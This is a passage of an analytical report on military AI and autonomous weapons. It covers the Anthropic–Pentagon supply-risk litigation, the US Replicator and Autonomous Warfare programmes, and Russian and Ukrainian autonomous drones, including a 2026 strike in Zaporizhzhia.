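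The majority's argument is strongest about future versions, since a military that relies on a frontier model also relies on whoever trains the next one. But that is equally true of every AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable". Amodei had said something similar about Claude and concluded that it should not control weapons. The judges instead concluded that the Pentagon could exclude it.

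Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she thought it covered only deceptive and deliberately subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also worried that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The courts also disagreed about why the government punished Anthropic. Lin thought it was reacting to public criticism and might have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought Hegseth was reacting to the refusal of a contract term he considered essential. If Lin is right, another company may be safer refusing in private. But a private refusal can't encourage competitors to hold out or reassure a rival army that human approval will last.

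On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

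For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling lets civilian agencies buy Claude and lets defence contractors use it in work for other customers. Neither court required the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms. Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so even a complete victory would protect Anthropic from punishment but give it no power over how the military uses AI.

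### Who took Anthropic's place

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon saying it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had presumably been negotiating since before the deadline. Google and xAI also signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2026. This is close to what the three-firm example predicts. The government needed only one willing seller and found several, so it did not need to compel anyone.

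Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts, so companies that signed afterwards would normally have had to accept the terms Anthropic refused. OpenAI's agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of misleading the public. He was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the business to OpenAI.

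His criticism is nevertheless plausible for weapons, because screening software can't determine whether a person will review an attack. Anthropic's prohibition covered unreviewed attacks, at least on paper, but Anthropic had no way to detect a violation. Screening software that worked would stop some requests automatically. It isn't obvious which would prevent more harm, since that depends on whether the government intends to honour the ban and which requests the software can recognise.

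OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon too quickly for the letter from Google and OpenAI employees to have much chance of preventing it. Some employees later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but they did so in a personal capacity, and their employers kept selling to the Pentagon.

The punishment may also deter other companies from refusing. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the full set of sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. In the three-firm example, if fear of similar sanctions cut each firm's chance of refusing from 80% to 50%, the chance that all three would refuse would fall from about one in two to about one in eight.

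Anthropic had an interest in making its losses look large, and the government pointed out that the company's revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the sanctions by then. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves only the defence exclusion in place, so the eventual loss may be much smaller than the estimate, but other companies had to make their decisions without knowing that.

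### What it cost to replace Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems. That deadline is the closest thing to an official estimate of how long a replacement would take, though it may have come from Trump's announcement of a six-month phase-out rather than from a study of the software. The Pentagon still had Claude in the meantime, so replacing it might have required money and staff time but left no unit without a model.

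It is unclear how far the removal got. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But the government argued in Lin's court that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The accounts may differ partly because Lin issued an injunction and many military users got Claude through other contractors.

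Contractors had more trouble. Trade associations told Lin that the sanctions had frozen partnerships and thrown "workflows into disarray", and that some members had to re-engineer products that used Claude. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Contractors had an incentive to exaggerate, since they wanted the court to stop the sanctions, but software built around one model usually does need retesting when the model changes.

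In the clearest case of substitution in Lin's order, one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. This shows that a contractor could replace Claude for at least one civilian job, but it is very little evidence about military planning, let alone weapons. Lin's order gives no figure for the total cost to the government.

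The Pentagon doesn't seem to have compared the cost of replacing Claude with the cost of milder options. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought Hegseth could reasonably make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude, which would have been slow and expensive. Lin found only boilerplate about less intrusive measures in the record of her case. The decision to replace Claude is therefore weak evidence that replacing it was cheap, since officials may have accepted a high cost or never worked out what it was.

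The dispute is better evidence about whether a government will accept a supplier's condition when replacing the supplier would be more disruptive. The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, so accepting the two exceptions would have changed almost nothing for it at the time. Replacing a model that Hegseth had praised was bound to cause some disruption, yet he chose to do it.

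There are two reasonable explanations for this: the Pentagon might want autonomous weapons in a few years, and conceding limits to one company would encourage others to ask for their own. The White House's June memorandum later applied much the same position to every AI supplier. However, Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the Pentagon might have accepted some wording on the exceptions if not for the public quarrel.

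### Why officials still wanted Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced a project to use Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed how they might work together on it. News outlets reported around the same time that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic an unacceptable threat weeks earlier. The D.C. Circuit had just left one of the two designations in force.

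Lin took this as further evidence that officials had never believed Anthropic would sabotage its products. Different parts of the government may instead have wanted different things. Cyber defence falls outside Anthropic's two exceptions, so the NSA could use Mythos without reopening the argument about weapons. The NSA, which protects computer networks, may also have considered going without the model a greater risk than any Anthropic posed.

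If no competitor could match Mythos, the episode is the best evidence in the dispute that some suppliers are hard to replace. The government could accept OpenAI's model for general military work, but it apparently did not want to do without a model with unusual abilities. Such an advantage is temporary because competitors release new models every few months. Lin's order contains no sign that Anthropic tried to make access to Mythos conditional on the Pentagon accepting limits on weapons. Anthropic offered national security customers free help with securing critical software.

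### Did the refusal delay any weapon?

The court cases can't tell us whether governments will build lethal autonomous weapons whatever AI companies promise. Lin's order doesn't identify any autonomous weapon that depended on getting Claude, and the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude in one. Many such weapons probably need only a narrow model, and for those, Anthropic withheld something the designers did not need.

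The refusal could have delayed a weapon only if some programme needed a frontier model and was ready to use it during 2026. Claude would also have had to be better for the job than anything OpenAI, Google or xAI could supply, or switching to their models would have had to take longer than the programme's schedule allowed. This is possible, and a secret programme would probably not appear in a contract dispute. But OpenAI reached an agreement so quickly that any delay from having no supplier at all would have been very short.

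The cases provide even less evidence about safety. Anthropic objected that Claude would make too many mistakes in an autonomous weapon. Whether its refusal prevented any mistakes depends on how often the competing models make the same ones, how thoroughly the Pentagon tests those models, and whether a person approves each attack. The judges had no reason to ask about these factors, because they were deciding whether the government had treated a supplier lawfully.

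## What the United States has funded and built

The Pentagon's budgets, plans and test results are better evidence of what it wants and how quickly it can get it than the Anthropic lawsuits are. The United States spends more on its military than any other country, so if money were enough to produce autonomous weapons, it should be among the first to have them.

It is officially unclear whether the United States has any lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), senior officials have not publicly confirmed that they are developing them, but have said the country may have to if its competitors do. This uncertainty concerns only weapons that attack without human supervision, since the primer puts supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, in a separate category.

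### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon wanted drones, boats and other machines cheap enough to lose in battle, to offset China's advantage in numbers. It put about $1 billion into the programme over two years.

DefenseScoop (2025) reported that when Replicator's deadline came in August 2025, current and former officials put deliveries in the hundreds. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Pentagon keeps the exact number secret. The target of "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means at most 999, so Replicator delivered less than half of its target.

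Replicator-1's former director, T.S. Allen, gave a more favourable account, saying the programme had been on track when he left a few months before the deadline (Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). MeriTalk reported that the programme had put thousands more drones under contract. If so, the Pentagon had found companies willing to sell and was waiting for them to deliver.

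Of the dozen or so systems that officials chose, three were unfinished or existed only as a concept, and others needed a lot of work before they could operate autonomously. In the summer of 2025, two autonomous boats collided during a test off California, which Responsible Statecraft attributed to a software fault. Asia Times, relaying a Reuters investigation of the Navy's drone boats, also mentions a support vessel that capsized. These problems were more basic than targeting, so a company's promise about targeting could not have caused them and better targeting software would not have prevented them.

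### From $226 million to $54.6 billion

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works with Special Operations Command. Defense One (2026) attributed Replicator's troubles partly to its lack of a permanent home and steady funding. The new group started with less money than Replicator had spent, but the Pentagon then requested about 240 times that starting amount for it.

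| Fiscal year | Replicator, then the Autonomous Warfare Group | Drones and autonomy across the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | About $1 billion in total | No comparable figure |
| 2026 | $225.9 million received | $13.4 billion requested |
| 2027 | $54.6 billion requested | $53.6 billion requested, all of it part of the $54.6 billion |

The comparison between $225.9 million and $54.6 billion is misleading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the 2027 figure combines all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, which other parts of the department used to pay for separately. Pentagon-wide figures in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) suggest that spending would grow about fourfold. Even that may be too high, because the 2027 figure includes "contested logistics", or supplying troops under attack.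 The armed services would run many of the programmes themselves.

The Pentagon may never get most of this money. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Officials said reconciliation would give them more time to spend the money, which suits technology that changes quickly. But the bill's passage was still in doubt in late October (Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). If Congress approved only the $1 billion, the office would get about 2% of its request, though that would be more than four times its 2026 budget.

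That vote also affects how easily the Pentagon could pay engineers enough to overcome their objections. In the earlier example, the higher pay cost $60 million a year. That is about 0.1% of $54.6 billion and 6% of $1 billion, but more than a quarter of the office's 2026 budget. Even a government with a huge military budget may have a programme whose own budget is too small to pay everyone extra.

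### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. The United States has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of mission, and last created one in 2019 (The Express Tribune, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The new command would have "service-like authorities", so it could buy equipment and shape careers somewhat like the Army or Navy. Vincent reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for it over the next year.

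The plan had support in Congress before Hegseth's speech. In June, a Senate committee included a similar command in its version of the annual defence bill (Novelly 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel also approved rules for autonomous weapons. But a new combatant command requires a law, and the committee's version of the bill is not law.

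Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, choose a commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth could use delegation to reorganise staff and programmes, but not to spend money that Congress has refused.

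The memo makes the command responsible for building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment with something cheaper. Neither phrase requires a weapon to choose its own targets; for example, a pilot could destroy a $5 million tank by remotely steering a $1,000 drone into it.

### What the machines do and what people decide

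Most American systems that people call autonomous are not lethal autonomous weapons. The table shows what the main kinds do in normal use.

| System | What the machine does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Small one-way attack drones | Stay stable in the air | A pilot steers them onto the target |
| Switchblade 600, a missile that circles over an area | Follows a chosen target and hits it | An operator picks the target and can call off the attack |
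| Ghost-X scout drone and Dive-LD submarine | Navigate and collect information | Where to search and what to do with the results |
| Collaborative combat aircraft, jets without crews | Fly alongside a crewed fighter and carry out assigned tasks | When to use weapons, according to the Air Force |
| Maven Smart System, targeting software | Combines data from many sensors and suggests targets | Whether to attack |
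| Defences against drones and missiles | Detect and track; some can also fire | Approves each shot, or supervises in automatic mode |

Only the last row clearly includes weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and those mostly shoot at objects with nobody aboard. The Pentagon requested $21 billion for a category that includes anti-drone technology, munitions and the crewless jets. But its public totals don't separate weapons that can fire by themselves from those that can't, so outsiders can't work out how much it spends on lethal autonomous weapons. The full $75 billion drone request can't serve as that figure because it also covers scout drones, spare parts and pilot training.

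Tan notes that only policy keeps some weapons semi-autonomous. Funding a drone with good cameras and a fast processor could therefore bring an autonomous version closer, even if nobody has asked for one.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the official definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that assigns targets to many drones at once, as well as the drones themselves. If such software picked a target and sent a drone to hit it with no one approving the attack, the software and drone together would count as an autonomous weapon, even if the drone only followed orders. Under that definition, Maven would become an autonomous weapon if the military removed the person who decides whether to attack, even if the drones stayed the same.

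CSIS also says that, "despite the marketing noise", nobody has fielded a drone that can plan its route, find its target and choose how to strike without help. But it later says in the same paper that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. For the United States, at least, it treats full autonomy as a capability the military does not yet have and should start experimenting with.

### The review in practice

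Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons. A working group of lawyers, testers and technical staff advises them. The directive does not apply to unarmed drones, cyber weapons, manually guided munitions or mines, so it does not cover part of the drone budget.

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to SOFREP. Breaking Defense suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and deadly enough to need the review, or the deputy secretary had waived it. Later statements were more ambiguous, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the process.

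The best-established autonomous weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, are exempt from the review. The number of reviews is therefore a poor measure of how many such weapons the United States military owns, and a count of zero does not mean it had none.

Congress should know more than the public about lethal autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon must send it a yearly report on their approval and deployment until the end of 2029. A law for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. No waiver since 2025 has become public, but the law does not require the Pentagon to publish them.

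Changes to the directive must also go to the committees within 30 days, so some members of Congress may have seen the update that was due in early September, though the public has not. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) suggested that a January memo from Hegseth had already removed the rule about "appropriate levels of human judgment". That is probably wrong, because the Congressional Research Service still listed the rule as policy in late March.

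Senator Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, asked Hegseth in June how a fast rewrite would protect American troops from their own weapons, and whether the Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone working on civilian harm. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would expel American forces from its bases. This is a military version of the argument that constraints impose little burden, since losing an air base could hurt American forces far more than a few more months of testing.

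A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". "In the loop" usually means that a person selects the target, which the directive does not require. The official may have meant only that a person switches the weapon on, but that would also be true of a weapon that then spends a week finding and attacking people on its own.

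The directive's testing rules are hard to combine with how the Pentagon wants to buy drones. A weapon must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the 2027 budget, said drones now evolve "in a timeframe of weeks". If a supplier changed a drone's targeting software every three weeks and each round of tests took six, the supplier would have produced two newer versions by the time one passed. The Pentagon could then use old software, test less or pay for faster tests. It has had fewer people to run tests since it cut its main testing office in 2025.

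### Who supplies the autonomy

Defence companies supply most of the software inside these machines. For Replicator, the Pentagon hired the start-ups Anduril and Swarm Aero and the established contractor L3Harris to write software that lets drones work in groups. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, has sold drones to the military for decades. For the crewless jets, the Air Force chose autonomy software from Shield AI, a start-up, and RTX, one of the largest contractors. Palantir provides Maven.

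Frontier AI companies have a much less visible role in the weapons themselves. Their models help staff analyse intelligence and write plans, and may become more important in software that turns a commander's instructions into tasks for many drones. If all of these companies refused military work, the drones would still work, though staff might take longer to decide where to send them. A refusal by the defence companies would stop most of the programmes in the table until the Pentagon found replacements. Commitments could therefore matter most if they came from companies that mainly sell weapons and military software, but few of those companies want to make them.

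Such a company might be harder to replace than the substitution argument implies. CSIS complains that each drone maker ships control software, such as Anduril's Lattice or AeroVironment's AV_Halo, that works only with its own drones. A government that lost one of these suppliers might have to replace both the drones and the software, and retrain the people who used them. Maven makes the Pentagon similarly dependent on Palantir, because in March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme and, in effect, central to its effort to connect the services' sensors and weapons.

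CSIS therefore wants the military to own the software that coordinates its drones, partly to protect it from the decisions of chief executives. The June memorandum's rule that no company may disable military AI has a similar aim. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), suppliers also need approval before they modify a system that American forces depend on. This requirement could affect friendly suppliers more than reluctant ones, because a start-up that updates its drones every few weeks would need permission each time.

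Elon Musk signed the 2018 pledge against supporting lethal autonomous weapons, but in September 2026 Hegseth named him, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and the politician Newt Gingrich to direct Project Meridian, which is to identify the technologies the American military must master. Advising on future technology does not necessarily break the pledge, but signing it did not keep Musk away from the Pentagon's weapons plans.

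### What slowed the programmes

Procurement problems seem to have hurt Replicator the most. Officers without technical expertise influenced which drones the Pentagon would buy in bulk, and the Pentagon didn't test some of them rigorously first. It then moved responsibility for drones several times. It replaced Replicator with the Autonomous Warfare Group, appointed a single manager for unmanned systems in July 2026 (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*), and announced the new command three months later. Each change may have been sensible, but staff field fewer drones while they adjust to new leadership.

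Software integration was the other large problem. The Army, Navy and Air Force are each building their own network to connect sensors and weapons, although the overall effort is meant to produce a single network. A 2025 Army memo quoted by Responsible Statecraft called a prototype network from Anduril, Palantir and others "very high risk" and warned, "We cannot control who sees what". In May 2026 the Army held an event where contractors tried to get their systems to exchange data. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll had told senators that Ukraine already connects every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network.

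There is less evidence about production. The Pentagon ordered thousands of drones but received only hundreds. This suggests that factories were slow, but it could also mean that officials signed the contracts late. The 2027 budget includes separate money for the industrial base, so the Pentagon evidently thinks it needs more production capacity.

No account of Replicator's troubles lists a company's refusal, an employee protest or the directive's senior review as a cause. This supports the claim that company commitments have made little difference so far, but only weakly, because the commitments applied to little of this work. If an operator picks the target, a firm that opposes only fully autonomous weapons has no reason to turn the work down. Money and willing suppliers were also not enough to get the weapons built on time, since the Pentagon had both and still missed a two-year deadline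 for machines much simpler than a weapon that can distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Ethical caution may have discouraged some programmes before they began. SOFREP quoted a commentator who thought the 2023 directive would give project managers a "green light", because the older version had left them unsure what they had to do. If people at the Pentagon wrongly believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited, as the former official recalled, some probably never proposed one. The 2023 directive was meant to correct that belief, and in doing so it may have removed a stronger restraint than the review itself.

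## Programmes in Russia, Ukraine, Israel and China

Russia spends far less on its military than the United States and has no company at the frontier of AI, but it has probably already used drones that choose their own targets. It had a reason to use them because Ukrainian jamming cuts the radio link between drones and their pilots, and Russian jamming has put the same pressure on Ukraine. Israel automated much of its targeting because it wanted more targets than its analysts could find. China has not fought a war in which outsiders could observe its newest weapons in use.

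### How jamming pushed out the pilot

The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers by video that the drone sends back by radio, and a jammer overwhelms that signal with noise. The link is usually weakest just before impact, when the drone is flying low, hills and buildings block the signal, and the target may have its own jammer. A pilot can fly ten kilometres without trouble and then lose the video in the last few hundred metres.

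Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack even if the link to its pilot fails. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks it across video frames and steers the drone towards it. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine Vision Tracking* reports that such tools appeared on first-person-view drones in early 2024. Russia later added them to the Molniya, a cheap attack drone shaped like a small aeroplane. When satellite navigation is jammed, drones can also navigate by comparing the camera's view with stored maps or pictures of the ground. According to ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, developers of the Russian Tyuvik drone said in 2025 that it could navigate and strike without contact with its pilot, but a person still chose the target.

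Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who used to advise the Ukrainian government, found that Ukrainian drones with such software often needed one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine (Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025)). If each drone costs $500, that cuts the cost of a hit from at least $4,000 to at most $1,000. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interview from the same month, Bondar said that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine. The saving therefore came from drones whose targets people had chosen, and no comparable figure exists for drones that choose their own targets.

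But the pilot still needs a clear picture until he or she marks the target. If the jamming starts two kilometres from the target, the pilot may not be able to see it. An army can then connect the pilot to the drone by fibre-optic cable or let the drone find the target on its own. In the game between North and South, jamming increases the competitive loss from requiring human approval.

### Who built Russia's autonomous drones

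The best evidence that Russia took this last step before 2026 concerns the V2U, a small drone that carries up to three kilograms of explosive for 40 to 60 kilometres. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which Bondar published in April 2026, draws on more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-phone modems in V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025. The ones they recovered that October and November had a camera, a laser altimeter and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots, but no modem or other means of contacting an operator.

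The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody controlled the later drones in flight. It is less clear what the earlier ones did autonomously. CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. It treats this as an autonomous decision, but Ukraine was still finding modems in V2Us two months later, so an operator might have redirected the seven drones. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise each other by marks painted on their wings, but concedes that this is an inference from pictures.

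The V2U reportedly finds its targets with YOLOv5, an image-recognition model that anyone can download. Joseph Redmon, who created the first YOLO models, announced in February 2020 that he had stopped working on computer vision, partly because of its military uses. Other developers continued, and a company unconnected to Redmon released YOLOv5 four months later. This is a clear example of the substitution argument, because Redmon was one of the most influential people in the field and his refusal does not seem to have hindered the Russian army.

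Volunteers and civilian engineers built the Molniya drone in garages from plywood and foam. It reached the front in May 2024 at a reported cost of about $300, and the Russian state paid for mass production only after the drone had proved useful. By contrast, Kronshtadt, a drone company that depended on state contracts, had been promising swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no sign that it had fielded any. By August 2025, observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

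ZALA, which makes the more expensive Lancet attack drone, seems to have reused civilian software. A Lancet operator mentioned an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over the final approach, and ZALA sells software called IRRA for drones that inspect energy infrastructure. The similar names suggest, but don't prove, that the code is the same. If it is, adapting civilian software for military use was easier than Verbruggen's 2019 paper would suggest, probably because Russia could test it in a war.

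Russia did all this while well behind in frontier AI. Its national strategy names the United States and China as the leaders, and aims to raise Russia's AI computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. Russian developers mostly adapt open-weight models from abroad, such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) calls the country a "laggard in frontier models" that invested heavily in narrower uses.

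A narrow model does limit what the drone can identify. According to CSIS, the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion, without understanding what they are. That may be enough to hit a lorry but not to tell whether it carries ammunition or food. Russia went ahead with the drone despite this limit, which fits the Future of Life Institute's argument that it is easier to build a weapon that kills effectively than one that can follow the laws of war.

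### The strike of 6 July 2026

Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. One of them killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. On 24 August The New York Times reported that this drone, a Molniya, had chosen its final target without a pilot.

Bondar told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. V2Us had probably already chosen targets themselves in 2025, and there may have been earlier civilian deaths that were not documented. Bondar's own study had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in April, without making clear whether anyone had died.

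According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, people launched the drone towards the petrol station. It navigated using pictures of the terrain stored on its computer. Near the station, the software was supposed to look for objects it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks, and dive onto one. But the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

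The Times relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. A summary by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, *NYT* (2026), lets readers separate what others could check from what only Ukraine has seen.

| Claim | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Some Molniyas carry a Jetson Orin | Wreckage of two drones | Reporters photographed it, and Nvidia identified the module |
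| Nobody steered the drones in flight | No control antennas and no radio signals from a group of about six | Mostly Ukrainian air defence and investigators |
| The software could choose a target | Unencrypted code listing the kinds of object to attack | Ukrainian investigators |
| The drone that killed the three people worked this way | Its wreckage and computer | Ukrainian investigators; the published article does not show the wreck |

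The code is the most important evidence, because the missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering. A drone without an antenna could be flying to fixed coordinates, as many cruise missiles do. Independent engineers could settle most of the doubt by examining the code and the computer from the fatal drone, but there is no public sign that any have.

Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons look frightening and in embarrassing the Western companies whose parts they contain. But three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, had already said that Russia was using the autonomous Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*), so Ukraine did not invent the drone to explain these deaths. There is little from the Russian side to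 compare with this. The Russian outlet Lenta.ru also relied on Beskrestnov when it covered the drones in September (*На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ*, 2026).

Some scepticism about the Molniya is out of date. *"Molniya" with AI* (2025), from the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, described the drone's AI as just a video tracker. This was fair for the ordinary model, which follows a moving shape after a pilot has marked it, but it does not fit a version without a radio, which has no pilot to mark a target. In July 2026 TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported that no independent laboratory had confirmed which chip was inside. Nvidia identified the chip a month later, but that left open what the code does.

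Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that an autonomous Molniya shot down over Zaporizhzhia had a separate circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the cover. It seems strange that its code was nevertheless unencrypted. Perhaps the makers relied on the explosive to keep the code secret.

A person chose the petrol station, and the drone was to choose an object within it. Nobody had picked out a particular tank, and nobody could call the drone off after launch, so it was much closer to a lethal autonomous weapon than to the Javelin missile, whose operator sees the target before firing. A lawyer could still argue that the drone was semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, on the grounds that the tanks at one petrol station are a "specific target group".

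The strike is weaker evidence that autonomous targeting endangers civilians. The three people died because the drone hit a building on its way to a petrol station in a city, and whoever sent explosives there had already put them at risk. A pilot with clear video might have flown round the building or broken off the attack, but one who had just lost the video might also have hit it.

It also shows a gap in the argument that safety constraints impose little burden. Russia has some reason to improve a drone that crashes into walls, but the drone is cheap and its mistakes over Zaporizhzhia kill Ukrainians, whereas the Patriot accidents of 2003 killed friendly aircrew. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing the autonomous version over the city since May, so the tests were attacks on an inhabited place. The deaths do not seem to have stopped the tests. In October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток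 уже неможливо* (2026) reported that the use of drones with AI was still growing and that jamming was becoming less effective.

### Ukraine's policy and its own tests

Ukraine's stated policy is that people decide whom to attack. CSIS research reported in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* found that Ukrainian forces kept a human "in the loop" and that operators could override autonomous functions at any time. Keeping a human in the loop means that a person must approve an attack, while an override only lets a person supervise it. The override also needs a radio link, and terminal guidance exists mainly for when that link fails, so a pilot can't call off a drone that has locked on and lost contact.

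Ukrainian officials have defended human control with varying firmness. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told AP (2026) in April that the aim was battlefield efficiency, not "100% autonomy", but also that Ukraine needed to decide faster than its enemy. An army that wants efficiency will keep people in charge only as long as they don't slow it down much. In Ukrinform's *Battlefield future depends on full system integration and decision automation* (2026), Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, a deputy commander-in-chief, went further than Tsvok and called for automated decision-making. Ukrainian soldiers interviewed in October for Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) said that people still made the decision to attack.

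Ukraine has also tested weapons that don't fit the policy. Meduza reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from those tests have become public. Testing far behind enemy lines protects Ukrainian troops from a drone's mistakes, but not the civilians who live there. President Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July, and in September Fedorov launched a private initiative to replace people on the battlefield with robots (Farrell (2026), in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*).

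Ukraine may have killed people with an autonomous weapon before Russia did. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relayed a New Scientist report that around mid-2024 ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they found, and killed two Russian soldiers. The source is a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, which had a commercial interest in advertising its product. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treated the report as unconfirmed two months later. If the report is true, nobody approved the individual attacks, and the main safeguard was the choice of an area where the testers expected to find only enemy soldiers.

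Ukraine also developed its targeting software without a frontier developer, by retraining publicly available models on classified footage from the front, which no AI company had. Foreign help mattered more for money and equipment than for software. Britain's defence ministry helps fund Tsvok's centre, and Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive until 2011, runs the drone maker Swift Beat. Google's since-abandoned promise not to build weapons did not apply to people who had left the company.

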